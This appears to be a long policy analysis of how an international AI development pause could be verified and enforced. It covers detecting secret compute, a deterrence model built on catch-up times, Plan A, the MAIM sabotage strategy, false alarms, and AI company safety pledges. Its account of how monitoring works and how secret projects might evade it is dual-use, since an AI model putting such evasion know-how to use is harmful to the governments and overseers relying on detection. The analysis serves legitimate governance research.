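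Electricity data may help detect smaller sites. The largest standalone cluster that the MIRI draft would leave unregistered has 16 H100 chips. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that such a cluster uses about 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as 20 American households. It also uses that power day and night, whereas most businesses use less when they close. Of 796 commercial buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts, only six had such a steady load.

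Utilities already do similar work. Sacramento's utility flagged customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts and passed the list to the police. In British Columbia, the power company compared the electricity entering each part of the grid with the amount recorded by meters, and reduced theft by cannabis growers more than 80%. Koopmanschap and Barten are less optimistic about power data, because millions of businesses use around 100 kilowatts. Parshall accepts that it only narrows the search. Inspectors would still have to visit buildings, in many scenarios making around 30,000 visits a year, as the US workplace safety agency already does. This would work well for a government looking for a rogue company on its own territory, but a government checking another state would have to get the data from that state.

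### What the chips are doing

Inspectors who find a chip still don't know what it is computing. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre could record its work and show that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to complete a forbidden run. Suppose a site with 10,000 H100 chips has 24 million chip-hours available in 100 days, and inspectors can verify all but 500,000 of them. Even at 50% utilisation, the unverified hours would provide about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the draft treaty's limit of 10^24. Inspectors would therefore have to verify about 98% of the site's chip-hours to show that the rest were too few for a forbidden run.

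Inspectors would not need to repeat all of the computing work. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes devices that record network traffic as it happens, so that the operator cannot rewrite the record later. Inspectors then pick entries at random and re-run them on isolated machines. If a forbidden run left traces in 500 entries and inspectors checked 1% of all entries, they would have more than a 99% chance of picking at least one of the 500.

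Both governments would have to trust the machines that did the re-running, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They see more promise in limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. Training one model across many groups requires moving far more data between them than the little needed to answer customers' questions. Engineers could probably build such limits with small changes to existing equipment, without waiting for the chip locks described earlier.

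*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates ordinary on-site inspection as "currently deployable" but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. The most demanding audits, which combine surprise visits, destructive testing of hardware samples and constant monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

### What the staff know

The Soviet case suggests that people may be a better source of evidence than buildings. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that researchers are not doing forbidden work, and puts whistleblowers first among the methods for finding secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar scheme for AI could also offer asylum to an informant's family.

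Several of the other methods have precedents. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may interview a site's staff, and the US nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But countries may agree to a method and never use it. The chemical weapons treaty also lets members demand short-notice inspections anywhere in another member state, and none has ever done so. Intelligence agencies commonly use polygraphs, but scientists have not shown that the tests are reliable for screening staff.

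Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the skills to push frontier AI forward, few enough for inspectors to interview a useful share of them. But early research leaves little physical evidence. Around half of the new techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments that needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Detection becomes more likely when researchers test whether a technique works at full scale, because that usually takes far more chips. If AI systems take over most of the research, a secret project would employ fewer people who might expose it, as Pasechnik did.

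### How long a follower needs to catch up

None of these methods works instantly, so their value depends on how long the response window is. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates its length with a model of a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or learning from what the leader has already done. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer.

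Suppose the gap is 100 points. The follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month, and diffusion closes 13.2% of whatever gap remains. In the first month it advances at a rate of 16.6 points, which would close the gap in six months if it lasted. When the gap has fallen to 50 points, the rate is down to 10, and at the very end only the 3.4 points from the follower's own research are left. The follower therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. In general,

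catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

where G is the gap, a is the follower's own progress per month and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

In the full model, research also speeds up as AI improves and compute grows. Gan takes the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes scenarios of AI development. These two figures imply that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion.

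Suppose both countries agree to pause, but the follower secretly continues and catches up with the paused leader after 12 months. Gan treats that moment as a breakout, so the response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart.

### What deterrence costs

Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and a further 4 for controlling the technology, which the two share equally unless one breaks out. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

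| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation (both pause) | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Breakout (it advances and the other never answers) | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Contested race (both advance) | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, but monitoring changes that. If the leader finds out in time, it restarts and both end up in a contested race, so a country that cheats is gambling between 3.2 and 1.0. Let d be the chance that it is caught in time. Cheating does not pay if

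3.2 × (1 − d) + 1.0 × d ≤ 2.5

which requires d to be at least 32%.

In the model, inspectors make findings at random times, at an average rate of m per month. Their chance of making at least one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so deterrence requires m to be at least 0.383/w. With a 12-month window, that is 0.032 per month, or one finding every 31 months on average. This rate is enough because a one-in-three chance of losing 1.5 outweighs a two-in-three chance of gaining 0.7.

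There is also an upper limit on m. Cooperation gives each country 1.5 more than a contested race, and monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.056 per month. At the start of the pause, the monitoring needed for deterrence reduces each country's payoff by 0.86, to 1.64, which is still better than the 1.0 from racing. The minimum m needed for deterrence reaches the upper limit when the window is 6.89 months. If the window is any shorter, that much monitoring would leave each country worse off than racing.

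### Why the window shrinks

During the pause, companies keep building data centres to serve their customers. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that a country's research capacity therefore doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later must make the same progress but has more chips to do it with.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after monitoring costs | Better than racing? |
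|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

Catch-up time passes the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. This can happen even if both countries have kept the agreement and the gap between their best models looks the same as on the first day. At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but inspections would cost each country 1.8 to protect a gain of 1.5.

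Some changes would postpone this date and others would bring it forward:

| Change to the baseline | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

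Matched safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe under a joint pause from 10% to 6.8% and raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country is then less tempted to cheat and will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. If monitoring costs half as much, the necessary window is 3.45 months. The figure of 31.8 arises because Gan's pause ends after 36 months, and a project that began any later could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

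The cost of monitoring is among the easier things for governments to change in advance. *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that research now would make later agreements cheaper to check and less of a security risk. The security risk may turn out to be a bigger problem than the expense. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, but the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a state.

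### Deterrence is not prevention

With a 12-month window and just enough monitoring to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. In the model, no country tries, because cheating is on average no better than complying. That depends on the government valuing the outcomes as Gan assumes. If it valued control at 5 instead of 4, for example, deterring it would require a 39% chance of being caught, and nobody outside that government could be sure which value it held.

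To limit a secret advance to at most a 10% chance of success, the parties would need 0.19 findings per month, six times as many as for deterrence. This would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what cooperation is worth to it. Even if the parties paid the most they rationally could, a secret advance at the start of the pause would succeed about half the time. To reach 10% without making the agreement worse than a race, they would have to cut the price of monitoring by about 70%.

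The Soviet programme gives some idea of how slow detection can be when nobody inspects. If secret AI projects also took an average of 14 and a half years to expose, the chance of exposing one within 12 months would be about 7%, far below the 32% that deterrence requires. One case is a poor basis for an average, and intelligence agencies have better tools now. Still, although Biopreparat had tens of thousands of employees and a fatal accident, most of the evidence governments had before 1989 was open to dispute.

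### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the payoffs to illustrate the argument and writes that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The results depend heavily on the assumed risks. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, which supplies the model's timings, racing leads to catastrophe about 80% of the time. With risks like that, the leader would at first rather tolerate a breakout than restart. Cooperation would be worthwhile only from month 6.1, when safety research had made restarting less dangerous, until month 10.4. If full-speed development carried a 25% risk instead of 75%, cooperation would hardly last beyond the first day, because there would be less to gain from it.

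The game could also be a stag hunt. If a country advancing alone faced a 35% risk of catastrophe instead of 20%, breaking out would be worth 2.45, slightly less than cooperating, so inspections would only have to provide reassurance.

The model probably overstates how far apart the two countries are, which makes an agreement look easier to sustain. In the model, the follower does only as much original research as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support, and gets most of its progress from diffusion. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the baseline cost no agreement would be worthwhile even at the start. At half that cost, an agreement could at least begin.

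Even a follower with a quarter of the leader's compute would have to be at least 4.9 months behind at the start. China's publicly available models are only three months behind, though unreleased American models may make the true gap wider.

Between countries of equal capability, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately, so the window depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. Monitoring at the baseline cost cannot sustain an agreement if six months is enough, but the agreement lasts until month 12.4 if it takes 12 months. Gan's main result may also be too pessimistic about the original pair, because it matters there too whether a lead is decisive. When the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts and still reaches the most advanced stage first, in month 39.6, so the breakout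 matters only if the follower can do something decisive with its temporary lead.

Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, however good the monitoring is. A country that expects the other to cheat gets 1.0 by cheating too. If it complies, it gets 1.0 when it finds out in time and 0.6 when it doesn't, so its average is lower. Monitoring therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each government still has to believe that the other will comply. Gan assumes there are no false alarms.

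### Plan A and its five-year pause

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

In the scenario, the two governments make their agreement in 2029. They let AI improve under a shared limit until 2035, pause at the level of the best human experts, and restart in 2040. They hope that by then those expert-level systems will have worked out how to make superintelligence safe.

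A 60-month pause fails Gan's test because, on the baseline figures, cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that to about 37 months if the pause were long enough. Under Gan's equations, the catch-up time near the end of the fifth year is only about 1.2 months, so monitoring would have to cost roughly a sixth of the baseline for the agreement to last.

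But the test depends on a cheating government being able to use its country's growing stock of chips in secret, which Plan A is designed to prevent. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped to write the plan, describes how the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side could audit. The planners expect to find 98.5% of existing chips and calculate that a secret project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

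If they are right, new data centres would no longer shrink the window, because a secret project would have only the chips it started with. Plan A even lets monitored compute grow quickly while holding back new training methods, on the theory that methods, unlike audited chips, can leak to a secret project. The project could still do more with its chips each year if it got better methods from outside or its own staff found them.

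The decade is the weakest number in the plan. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project says its team disagreed about secret projects and remains very uncertain about them. A passage quoted in the discussion there estimates that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The discussion gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents before allowing for later detection, nearly as many as OpenAI has today. Another participant thinks secret projects would be much more worrying if the agreement began deep into an intelligence explosion, for instance after AI had automated machine-learning engineering, but that the prospects would be very good if it began a year before that point, as in the scenario.

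The monitoring technology is not ready either. Astral Codex Ten puts it one to two years away, which is sooner than Scher and Thiergart expected for most methods. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the plan's own assessment lists core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. He also disputes that such an agreement could work without trust, since the two governments would still have to trust each other's first declaration of chips, the monitoring equipment and whoever settled disputes. But a pause that starts in 2035 leaves time to develop the equipment, and inspectors could begin counting chips long before the equipment was finished.

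The researcher Tom Davidson raises a different objection, about the "dry tinder" that Plan A would accumulate. Each country would have huge numbers of audited chips on its own territory, and a government that abandoned the agreement could quickly turn them to forbidden research. Gan's shrinking window applies in full here. Inspectors would know as soon as the government expelled them or disconnected their equipment, but two years into the pause, the other side would have less than six months to respond. Near the end of the fifth year, it would have little more than one month.

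## Making the response to defection credible

An inspector's report deters a secret project only if the other parties would respond in a way the cheater dislikes, and if the cheater expects them to. For states that deal with each other year after year, the obvious response is to stop cooperating with the cheater.

### How much patience cooperation needs

Suppose two states decide each year whether to keep a moratorium. In a year when both keep it, each gets a payoff of 3. A state that defects while the other complies gets 5 that year, but the other then resumes development for good, and both get 1 in every later year.

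Whether defection pays depends on how much a government cares about the future. Its discount factor, δ, is the value it puts today on a payoff of 1 next year. A payoff of x every year, starting now, is then worth x/(1 − δ) in total. Keeping the moratorium is worth 3/(1 − δ), and defecting is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that keeping it is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ

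which means that δ must be at least 0.5.

Now suppose a defection has a chance q of being decisive. The defector builds superintelligence before the other state can answer, nobody can punish it, and it gets 5 every year from then on. The condition becomes

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ(5q + 1 − q)

or δ ≥ 0.5/(1 − q).

| Chance that defection is decisive | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.56 |
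| 30% | 0.71 |
| 40% | 0.83 |
| Above 50% | No patience is enough |

When q is above 50%, defecting yields more than 3 a year on average, so even a government that valued the distant future as highly as the present would defect. Governments can also be impatient because they may lose power. One that sees a 30% chance of losing power each year, and does not care what happens afterwards, has a discount factor of at most 0.7, which is slightly too low to prevent defection when q is 30%.

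### Whether a moratorium fails because the game ends

Cooperation over fishing or the climate can improve with time, because countries deal with each other repeatedly and can see the damage. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that the race to artificial general intelligence may be more like a single round, in which whoever gets there first locks in the lead. Without a later round, countries could not deter defection by threatening to punish it afterwards.

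The mere possibility that the game will end does little harm to cooperation. If the game has a 10% chance of stopping each year for reasons neither state controls, the discount factor falls by a tenth, and patient states can still cooperate.

A known end date undermines the threat of punishment if the moratorium is a prisoner's dilemma. Both states cheat in the last year because nobody can punish them afterwards. Since they will cheat that year regardless, the threat of retaliation no longer deters cheating the year before, and the same reasoning runs back to the first year. A moratorium that lasts until stated conditions are met avoids a fixed last year, though the problem may return as the conditions come close to being met. The problem does not arise in a stag hunt, where each state prefers to comply in the last year if the other does.

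The argument is most serious when a defector can win outright and so end the game, and q is the probability of this. With the payoffs above, a moratorium fails if q is over 50%. A larger prize lowers this threshold. If winning were worth 10 a year, even a perfectly patient state would defect once q passed 22%. Better inspection lowers q, and so does anything that gives other states more time to respond.

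The winner may also lose control of what it builds. If a decisive defection carries a 15% chance of a catastrophe worth −10 a year, its average value falls from 5 to 2.75, which is less than the value of cooperation. A state with a discount factor above 0.89 would then comply even if its defection were certain to be decisive. *Why AGI is not like climate change* treats this risk as the best counterargument to its own case, but adds that the danger restrains rivals only if they believe in it.

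### Carrying out a threat that has failed

So far we have assumed that the injured state always punishes defection, but it may not want to. Suppose it loses 10 from a defection and would lose another 5 by retaliating, which wouldn't undo the damage. If it makes no threat, its rival defects half the time, for an average loss of 5. A threat the rival believes cuts the chance of defection to 10%, and the average loss to 0.1 × 15, or 1.5. But if the rival defects anyway, carrying out the threat raises the loss from 10 to 15, and a rival that can work this out may not believe the threat.

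The philosopher Gregory Kavka examined the nuclear version in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). Threatening to kill millions of civilians might be the best way to prevent a war, but carrying out the threat after it failed would be wrong. He concluded that it can be right to intend something it would be wrong to do. A rational and good person could not form that intention, because she would know she had good reason not to act on it. It might therefore be right for her to corrupt herself until she could. A government might do this by putting a vengeful general in charge of its missiles.

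David Gauthier replied in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984) that we should judge the policy as a whole. An average loss of 1.5 is better than one of 5, so it is rational to adopt the policy. Retaliating is part of that policy, so it is rational too, even if the threat has failed. In this example, the policy is worth adopting if the threat reduces the chance of defection to less than a third.

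Kavka had already devised a case that makes this hard to accept. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You get the money whether or not you drink it. Most people find they cannot form the intention, because they know they will have no reason to drink when the afternoon comes. Derek Parfit objected in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that even when it is rational to make yourself act irrationally, the later act is still irrational.

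Gauthier later weakened his position in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), where he proposed that a person should carry out a plan only if she expects to do better by it than if she had never adopted it. Keeping a promise to refrain can pass this test when the other side has kept its own promise. Retaliating after a failed threat does not pass, because the state loses 15, whereas it would have lost 10 to the defection if it had made no threat. If he is right, a moratorium can rely more on its members' promises than on their threats.

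The puzzle matters much less when the response can still stop the project. Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens to harm the cheater, from deterrence by denial, which threatens to make the cheating fail. A state benefits from disabling a rival's project before it is finished, so the rival has good reason to expect that response.

### Automatic and delegated responses

A government can make a threat of punishment more credible by taking the decision away from whoever would be tempted to cancel it. The chip locks described earlier could do this if each side's locks stayed in force only while the other side's did. Governments could also pass laws under which sanctions take effect without a vote once an inspectorate finds a violation.

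In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a more drastic system, called Perimeter. If it detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and lost contact with the leadership, officers in a bunker could order a retaliatory launch. Such a system deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, and the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret. It may still have made war less likely, because leaders who were sure of retaliating had less reason to launch early on an uncertain warning.

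An automatic response could be triggered by mistake, with nobody able to stop it. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Leaving the decision to somebody like Petrov keeps human judgement, but brings back some of the doubt about whether the response will happen, which an automatic system is meant to remove.

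### Four possible responses

| Response | Time to take effect | Main cost to the responder | Effect on the forbidden project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming development | Months | A new race, with its risks | None directly |
| Sanctions | Months or years | Lost trade | Slows it if they cut off essential supplies |
| Sabotage | Days, if prepared in advance | Possible retaliation | Delays it |
| Military strikes | Hours or days | Possible war | Destroys equipment but not knowledge |

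Resuming development requires no access to the cheater's territory, but it recreates the danger the moratorium was meant to prevent. Gan found that a leader that thinks a race is dangerous enough may prefer to tolerate the breach.

Governments find sanctions easier to carry out because they can reverse them, but sanctions have a weak record. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott judged 40 of 115 twentieth-century cases at least partly successful, and the political scientist Robert Pape accepted only five of those 40. Even successful sanctions usually take longer than the few months a response window might last.

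Sabotage can work within the window, but it seldom ends a programme. The Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have, according to David Abecassis in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*. But repeated delays may be enough. A project that needs 12 months of work takes 36 months if an attack every four months destroys three months of progress, but only 16 if an attack every six months destroys two.

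Military strikes against nuclear programmes have a mixed record. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then began a larger and more secret nuclear weapons programme. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria did not rebuild it. Neither country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known plan for using such threats against AI projects is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, set it out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They dismiss a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

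The argument is that rival states would fear that the project will either give its owner military dominance or escape its owner's control, so they would disable it before either could happen. A government that expects this has little reason to begin the project.

States would escalate in stages, from spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest measures gives the other side a chance to back down.

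Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they are advocating attacks. They describe a situation that may soon exist between the major powers. To make it safer, they suggest that governments explain their escalation ladders in advance and keep discussing which projects they would find intolerable. Governments should also put data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid protecting them so heavily that sabotage becomes impossible. Inspections, later helped by AI, would show which data centres only serve customers.

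The clearest red line Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) offer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human involvement. They add that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act.

MAIM relies mainly on prevention, although its name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and point out that sabotage can deter a project even if nobody can tell who did it. Relying on prevention also avoids much of Kavka's puzzle, at least on the lower rungs of escalation. If sabotage fails, the next threat is a war that would hurt both sides, and the puzzle applies again.

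### Whether rivals could see enough

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that a stand-off based on sabotage is stable only if each side can see the other's projects and can damage them. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts the first condition. Chips and data centres are easy to count but can be poor measures of progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed much less infrastructure than they had expected. Arnold adds that a breakthrough could come quickly and spies would have to watch many laboratories at once. The same spying could also help a state steal the technology.

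He especially worries about how fear affects two governments that lack clear information. Each may reason that the other will attack if it thinks superintelligence is close, and conclude that it should attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals would improve visibility. That seems true of the inspections. But a government that prepares sabotage in advance can also act on a mistake sooner, so the plan is safer only if it includes the inspections. Abecassis points out that states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, yet they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

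### Whether anyone would attack

Michael Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND do not find the threat credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr explains that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks neither would have intelligence reliable enough to justify starting a war. A state that finished its superintelligence in time could use it to prevent the attack.

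The target could threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of a nuclear strike. Hendrycks and Khoja use Iran as their comparison, but Iran could not make such a threat.

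Secret sabotage is less likely to start a war, but it may become harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, a situation they consider dangerously unstable. Abecassis has taken part in exercises in which players acting for the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. The attacks slowed both sides, but he has not yet seen them stop development. He doubts that a delay would deter a government that hoped to dominate the world.

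Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would be useful even against a government determined to go ahead. The government would have to spend money on protecting its data centres instead of on research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They do not believe a state would persist if it expected such a strong response. That claim depends on how large a capability gap the state's rivals expect. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that China would probably not lose its standing if its systems stayed nearly as good as America's. A three-month lag would then hardly be worth a war, although it could become a very large gap if AI took over the research.

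### Whether the red lines are clear

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI systems take over a little more of AI research each month. A state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack in response, which Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis all call salami slicing. Waiting to respond until AI research is fully automated would leave very little margin for error.

Hendrycks and Khoja maintain that a red line can be vague. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has used one to bring down its power grid. The comparison is not very reassuring, because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas Anthropic's engineers and outside evaluators have had to argue over measurements to decide how much AI has accelerated the company's work.

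Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. A moratorium with a compute limit and inspectors does something similar, which provides the visibility and clear threshold that MAIM lacks, but it would still need a response to violations. In 2023, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, wrote in *Time* that parties to such an agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

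Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI facilities so that an attack could not succeed. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to deter conflict through resilience. This approach makes sense if superintelligence arrives gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects, but it fits badly with a moratorium because inspectors would struggle to find hidden and dispersed data centres.

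### When the alarm is wrong

Suppose 5% of states cheat in a given year. Monitoring catches 80% of the cheats and wrongly flags 10% of the states that comply. Among 1,000 states observed for a year, the results would be:

| | Cheating | Complying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or 30%, are correct, even though the system catches four in five cheats. This is because compliers outnumber cheats 19 to 1, and some of them set off false alarms.

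If retaliation followed every alarm automatically, seven out of ten punishments would fall on innocent states. Even if all ten parties complied, the chance of at least one false alarm each year would be 65%. If any alarm ended the agreement for good, as in the repeated game at the start, the moratorium would probably not last its first year.

False alarms also weaken deterrence. A state that cheats faces an 80% chance of punishment, but one that complies still faces a 10% chance, so cheating raises the risk by only 70 percentage points. To deter a state that would gain G from cheating, the penalty has to be at least G/0.7 instead of G/0.8.

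Milder punishments do less damage when imposed by mistake, but they also deter less. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no chance that a defection is decisive, two years of mutual defection followed by a return to the moratorium are enough to make cheating unprofitable. If a defection has a 30% chance of being decisive, the punishment has to last nine years, which does more damage if it is imposed by mistake.

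A second check makes an alarm much more reliable. If the second check is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, two alarms in a row are right 77% of the time. But only 64% of cheats would set off both alarms, and checking again uses up part of the response window. Two agencies that rely on the same satellite image or informant would also tend to make the same mistake.

How sure a government must be that a breach is real depends on how it would respond. Acting on an alarm that is right 30% of the time is worthwhile if responding to a real breach does at least 2.4 times as much good as responding to a false alarm does harm. An urgent inspection easily meets this condition, and a pause in chip deliveries probably does. The parties could make both automatic, since they can apologise and resume deliveries if they were wrong. Missile strikes can't be reversed, so a government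 would need to be surer of a breach before launching them.

But a frightened government may decide differently. If it thinks missing a real breach would be 20 times as bad as attacking an innocent state, it will attack whenever the chance of cheating is above 4.8%. In this example, every state has a 5% chance of cheating before any alarm has sounded, so such a government would attack without evidence, which is the spiral that Arnold describes.

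Governments do come close to acting on bad intelligence. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). An analyst at US Special Operations Command had produced the report with a large language model, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship (Biddle, 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*). They came close to boarding it (The Straits Times, 2026, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*), but the analyst had misidentified the cargo. The story rests on four anonymous sources. If it is accurate, a rule that sent troops as soon as such a report arrived would have put them on a Chinese ship by mistake.

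### Actors with little to lose

A threat works only on someone who has something to lose and believes that complying will protect it. A small group with a stolen model may have few assets and no known address, and its members may not fear prison. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore leaves terrorists out of its deterrence plan and relies on keeping advanced chips and model weights away from them.

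Governments can still threaten the people such a group depends on. A company that rents out chips has a business to protect, and it could lose its licence if it did not check its customers. A host government could face penalties for ignoring a project on its territory. Even a credible threat does not always work. In 2001, the Taliban refused to hand over Osama bin Laden despite the near certainty of an American attack.

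An outsider state already under heavy sanctions has less to fear from new ones. North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests by 2017 after the UN Security Council imposed sanctions over its first in 2006. Cutting off a state like this from chips would work better than taking away what little trade it has left. Sabotage might also work if the state's AI project was small and its allies did not rebuild it.

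The parties would also have to promise not to harm a state that gave up its project. Libya abandoned its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. In 2011, NATO bombed Libyan forces during an uprising, and rebels killed the country's leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's foreign ministry said that year that Libya had been tricked into disarming. A government that believes this will expect to be harmed whether or not it complies, and a stronger threat will only give it another reason to finish its project.

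## Judging the pledges AI companies have made

AI companies have been promising since 2018 to slow down or stop if AI becomes too dangerous. They made these promises while competing for customers, staff and investors, so their record is a small test of whether companies keep precommitments under competition.

| Promise | Trigger | Who can check | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018: stop competing with a safer project and help it | The project comes close to artificial general intelligence | Only OpenAI, which judges the project's values and progress | Reputation |
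| Anthropic, 2023: train and release no dangerous model without adequate safeguards | A model reaches a stated capability | Mostly Anthropic, from its own tests | Reputation |
| Anthropic, February 2026: delay if far ahead, or if all close rivals are careful | A model that can automate AI research, plus strong evidence about rivals | Anthropic, with some outside review | Reputation |
| Anthropic, September 2026: give outside evaluators the access an employee has | None, since it applied at once | The evaluators | Criticism from the evaluators |
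| Anthropic, November 2026: wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | The end of training | Evaluators, if they can see how staff use the model | Very little, since it is an experiment |

No company put down a deposit, and no outsider can enforce any of these promises.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, when it was still a nonprofit. OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with no time for safety, so it pledged that if a project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

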